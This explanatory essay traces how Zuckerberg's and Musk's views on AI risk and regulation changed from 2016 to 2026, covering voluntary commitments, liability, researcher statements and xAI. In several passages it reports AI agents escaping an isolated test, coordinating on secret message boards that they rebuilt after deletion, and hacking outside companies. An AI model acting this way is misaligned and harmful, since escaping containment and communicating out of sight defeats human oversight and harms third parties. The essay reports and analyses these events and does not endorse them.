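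Zuckerberg argued that companies will make their agents more aligned, and that much of their incentive comes from customers, who won't want agents that don't do what they ask. As an example, he said Meta had held back its own agent, Muse, over safety and security concerns. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote in a post quoted in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

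The Muse delay is some evidence that a company can restrain itself. But events that summer had exposed a gap in the argument. An OpenAI agent broke out of a test that was meant to be isolated and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No customer had chosen that agent, and the victim was a third party. Platformer reports that OpenAI's agents had coordinated their escape on secret message boards, which they rebuilt after OpenAI deleted them. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that one of Meta's models also hacked another company, days before Zuckerberg published his essay.

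Liability can fill part of the gap. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI now faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack. But a court can make a company pay only after the harm, and only as much as the company has, so liability does little to discourage a company from risking a disaster that could kill everyone.

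Zuckerberg does support commitments that companies make voluntarily. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, was the first to report his part in the accord that technology executives agreed at the White House on 29 September. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, the idea came from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, and Zuckerberg sent round a draft before the executives met.

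The accord asks companies to monitor what their models can do and how well aligned they are. It also calls for outside assessments and for an independent committee of directors to review internal reports, which resembles the arrangement Zuckerberg had announced for Meta. It sets no penalties or timetable. Zuckerberg told reporters it was only "a start".

### Disagreement inside Meta

Some senior people at Meta have taken a darker view of AI than Zuckerberg. In July 2026, the month before his essay, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to develop a framework for overseeing AI development and slowing it, which is not the same as an immediate halt. Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, signed the statement, according to Platformer. She wanted the government to be able to set the pace of development, which Zuckerberg wants to leave to each company.

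Wang's position is less clear. On 22 November he wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". He said people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI and criticised industry colleagues who treat superintelligence as inevitable.

After an outcry, Wang defended his employer. Giella (2026) reports in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that Wang said he was proud of the safety work he and Zuckerberg had done, and cited Zuckerberg's call to devote most computing power to customers. So the two men largely agree on self-improvement. But Wang had also written that it was "equally hard" to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than humans in every field. Reserving computing power for customers doesn't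 address that worry, because it applies just as much to a superintelligence that works for customers.

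## Why did Musk call Zuckerberg's understanding limited, and does his own record fit his warnings?

Musk's tweet gave no reasons, as SiliconANGLE's *Elon vs. Mark* (2017) pointed out the same day, so we have to infer them from his other statements. He most likely thought Zuckerberg was answering a warning about general AI with facts about narrow AI. Seven months later, Musk accused another sceptic of that mistake.

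His conduct is harder to reconcile with his warnings. He helped start two of the companies in the race he warned about, and he has largely dropped his call for governments to regulate early.

### The exchange with Pinker

In February 2018 the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker said on a podcast that Musk would give up making self-driving cars if he were "really serious about the AI threat". Pinker added that Musk was not worried about his cars deciding to mow people down.

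*Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker Over Comments Dismissing the Threat* (Morris, 2018) quotes Musk's tweeted reply that humanity was "in deep trouble" if even Pinker didn't understand the difference between narrow AI, such as a car, and general AI, which has "a million times more compute power and an open-ended utility function".

A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes, and a system built around one acts to get the highest score it can. Driving software has a limited job, which is to reach a destination without hitting anything. An open-ended function puts no such limit on what the system might do for a higher score. The investment program that starts a war in the Herzog documentary shows what Musk had in mind. (His "million times" was a guess, since nobody had built a general AI to measure.)

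Zuckerberg's examples in July 2017 were safer cars and better diagnosis, both narrow AI. Musk's tweet makes sense if he thought Zuckerberg was confusing narrow AI with general AI, as he later thought Pinker was. It was still unfair, because Zuckerberg's remarks in 2016 suggest that he knew the difference and thought general AI was too distant to worry about.

Musk's answer to Pinker was right about cars. A Tesla that never runs anyone over is no evidence about general AI, and a person can build Teslas and fear general AI without contradiction. Morris called Pinker's remark "deeply silly", though he accepted that Tesla's work might contribute something to general AI. But Musk could no longer rely on this answer after 2023, when he founded a company to build general AI.

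### The argument for early regulation

Musk gave the governors most of his argument in July 2017, and e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview* has the transcript. With the fear that Metz summarizes added as the second step, it runs like this:

1. Machines may come to exceed people. Musk said robots would do everything better than us, "Bar nothing."
2. Machines smarter than people could turn against them.
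3. Governments usually regulate late. Bad things happen, the public protests, companies resist, and a regulator arrives years afterwards.
4. People can live with that delay for cars, aircraft, drugs and food, which harm some people but not society as a whole. AI could end civilisation, so rules made after the disaster would come too late.
5. Companies can't solve the problem by slowing down on their own. If a competitor is building AI and you aren't, "they will crush you", and shareholders will ask why you aren't going faster.
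6. So governments should regulate early and make every company pause until regulators are satisfied that it is safe to continue.

In 2016 and 2017 Zuckerberg addressed the beginning and end of Musk's argument. He said nobody understood intelligence, which suggested that machines would not surpass people soon, though not that they never would. He denied that machines would turn on people unless somebody made a serious mistake. He also argued that delay would cost lives, which is a reason against regulation if the rules slow every kind of AI. He did not discuss how late regulators usually act or whether competition stops companies from being careful.

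By 2026 he had nearly reversed this. He accepted the danger but disputed the point about competition, because he thought customers and lawsuits would keep each company careful.

The argument only requires people to think a disaster likely enough to justify preparing for it. Its practical weakness is that Musk wanted companies to wait until regulators were "convinced that it is safe to proceed" but offered no test of safety. It is hard to see what test anyone could have written in 2017 for a system that did not exist, and without one regulators could only guess. The argument better supports rules that let governments see what companies are building, so that officials can act quickly if they have to.

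### From fringe view to common worry

At a conference in Palm Springs in March 2018, Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, said that AI systems were too limited to justify spending so much time on superintelligence. He said that Musk's supporters were philosophers, social scientists and writers, and that among AI scientists theirs was "very much a fringe argument".

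Etzioni was probably right that most of his colleagues were unconcerned, but "fringe" was already an exaggeration. Metz also quoted Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist, who said of the systems being built that "we cannot understand their impact". DeepMind and OpenAI both had safety research groups.

The description is wrong now. In May 2023 hundreds of AI experts and other public figures signed the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and puts that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 AI professors signed, including Selman and the two most-cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic also signed.

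In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies went further in a statement asking the government for a way to slow development. In September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years at more than 10%, according to the Chinese news report *马斯克质疑AI巨头自相矛盾* (澎湃新闻, 2026). He also said nobody had yet solved the alignment of superintelligence.

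These statements don't show what share of researchers agree, because worried researchers are more likely to sign. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, still treats safety as an engineering problem and opposes slowing the whole industry. But Musk's fear now has the support Etzioni said it lacked, from many people who build AI.

### Early motives

Critics of the 2023 statement complained that some signatories were still funding the research they warned about. People had said the same of Musk for years. Neither this inconsistency nor self-promotion would make his argument wrong. But his conduct does matter when deciding, for example, how far to trust his judgment if he gives odds without reasons, and whether he should be the one building the technology.

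In the Vanity Fair article, as quoted by Clancy, Andrew Ng found it "fascinating" how quickly Musk had "inserted himself into the conversation on A.I." and said Musk correctly saw that AI would create tremendous value. Ng may have been right, but anyone who thinks AI will be powerful enough to be dangerous will also expect it to be worth a lot of money. A profit motive also doesn't easily explain why Musk asked for regulators who could make his own companies pause, unless he hoped they would hold back his rivals more.

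Musk's phone call to LeCun a few weeks after the Palo Alto dinner conflicts less with his warnings than it seems to, because he wanted the names of top AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars, which are narrow AI. On a Tesla earnings call in 2018, he scolded the news media for ignoring the deaths that self-driving technology could prevent. Metz found this "remarkable" from someone who called AI a danger to humanity. Zuckerberg had made the same argument in his backyard, so the two men had little to disagree about on self-driving cars.

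OpenAI is different because Musk co-founded it in 2015 to create superintelligence, with safeguards. The best evidence of his motives comes from his lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. He filed it in 2024 over the company's change from nonprofit to profit-making, and it went to trial in Oakland in April 2026.

Musk testified that he once asked Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. By his account, quoted in Emirates 24|7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, Page said that would be fine as long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Musk said this insult was the reason OpenAI exists.

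The court filings point to a second motive. Mother Jones' *The Oligarchy Is Afraid of Itself Too* reports that Musk came to fear "a unipolar world where any one person would control AI", and that he had Hassabis in mind. In 2015 he shared draft language for the new laboratory, which was meant to ensure that "the power of digital intelligence is not overly concentrated". Zuckerberg started from the same fear in 2026 when he argued for giving everyone a superintelligence. Musk has proposed a similar remedy, a personal AI for every individual, according to Kahn's *Elon Musk’s $6 billion xAI fundraise shows he’s serious* (2024).

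But in September 2017, two months after he asked the governors for regulators, Musk wanted to "unequivocally have initial control" of a restructured OpenAI. Two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote back that they too feared Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship" (AGI is another name for general AI). They said this made it a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk left OpenAI early in 2018.

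Those emails are better evidence than the testimony because their writers were not yet fighting a lawsuit. They suggest that Musk's fear was real, since he expressed it in private to people who shared it. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, implied at the trial that Musk worried most when someone else was in charge. The emails support that view too. Musk seems to have thought that one person's control of AI was dangerous but to have made an exception for himself.

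### xAI

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing more advanced AI. By July he was promoting his own company, xAI, saying it would build safer AI. He theorized that a "maximally curious" superintelligence would find humanity too interesting to destroy. Fortune (2023) objected with a 1967 short story in which a supercomputer keeps five people alive to torture them. Scientists are also very interested in laboratory mice, but their interest doesn't protect the mice from harm.

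LeCun accused Musk of inconsistency in May 2024, after xAI announced it had raised $6 billion. He pointed out that Musk had signed the pause letter and was now pushing xAI to create extremely powerful models. Musk replied that LeCun was following Zuckerberg's orders and implied that LeCun's best research was behind him, but he did not address the accusation.

Musk's remarks to the governors suggest a better reply. If a company that stops alone gets crushed, someone can sincerely want every company to pause and still compete until they all do. But a new competitor also gives the others a reason to hurry, so this argument defends xAI only if xAI is enough safer than its rivals to offset that added pressure. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who testified at the trial, said that the "winner-take-all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity (Jamaica Gleaner (2026)).

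There is little sign that xAI is safer. Its chatbot, Grok, has posted racist messages and generated sexual images of children, according to Axios. The company does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, through which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others share information about threats (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*).

Musk's testimony also undermined the defence. He said the way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it, and then acknowledged that xAI is run for profit. Savitt asked him about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for the document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Musk replied, "Why would it be a card?", although xAI publishes such documents too and calls them model cards.

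### "Join the club"

SpaceX, which had bought xAI shortly before the trial, has since sold shares to the public. In July 2026 Musk gave The Economist a long interview, part of which appears in the transcript *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). He expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years and thought humans were unlikely to still be in control in ten. He compared people to chimpanzees, which nobody would expect to be in charge of a far more intelligent species.

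The interviewer reminded Musk that he had once put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%. Musk did not repeat the figure, but said the risk was "not zero" and that he had decided to "look on the bright side". He also admitted that founding OpenAI had unintentionally sped up AI. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) quotes his remark that AI seemed bound to accelerate whatever anyone did, so people could either be sad about it or "join the club".

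Musk went further and said that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome was abundance for everyone. This departs further from his old position than founding xAI did. A danger can be intolerable even when a good outcome is the most likely one. If the chance of extinction were 15%, survival would be much more likely, but few people would board an aircraft at those odds. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* observed that his optimism "conveniently serves his own interests".

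Musk has also changed his mind about who should check the companies. He now wants rival laboratories to inspect one another's models for a week or two before release, with the government acting only if a company ignores a problem. He says officials lack the technical understanding to judge. Rivals have that understanding and a motive to expose one another's faults. But a review just before release would have come too late to stop OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, which they did during an internal test. It also would not make anyone slow down, which Musk had told the governors was a job for regulators.

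Brewster (2026) reported in *'Dario is right'* that Musk replied with those words when Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. Musk later said he agreed about the danger but did not accept the whole plan. Three days after the post, at a conference in Los Angeles, he mocked people at OpenAI and Anthropic for announcing a 10% chance of destroying humanity while asking investors how many shares they would like. But Musk had given odds at least that high himself, and his own company SpaceX had already sold shares to investors.

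Musk is still afraid of AI. He told The Economist that it could take him from "exhilaration to terror" in a single day. On 19 October he wrote that "super persuasive super intelligences" might "one-shot" many people. The term is gaming slang for defeating someone with a single blow. "I might be one of them," he added, according to EconoTimes' *Elon Musk Says Many Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super Intelligences* (2026).
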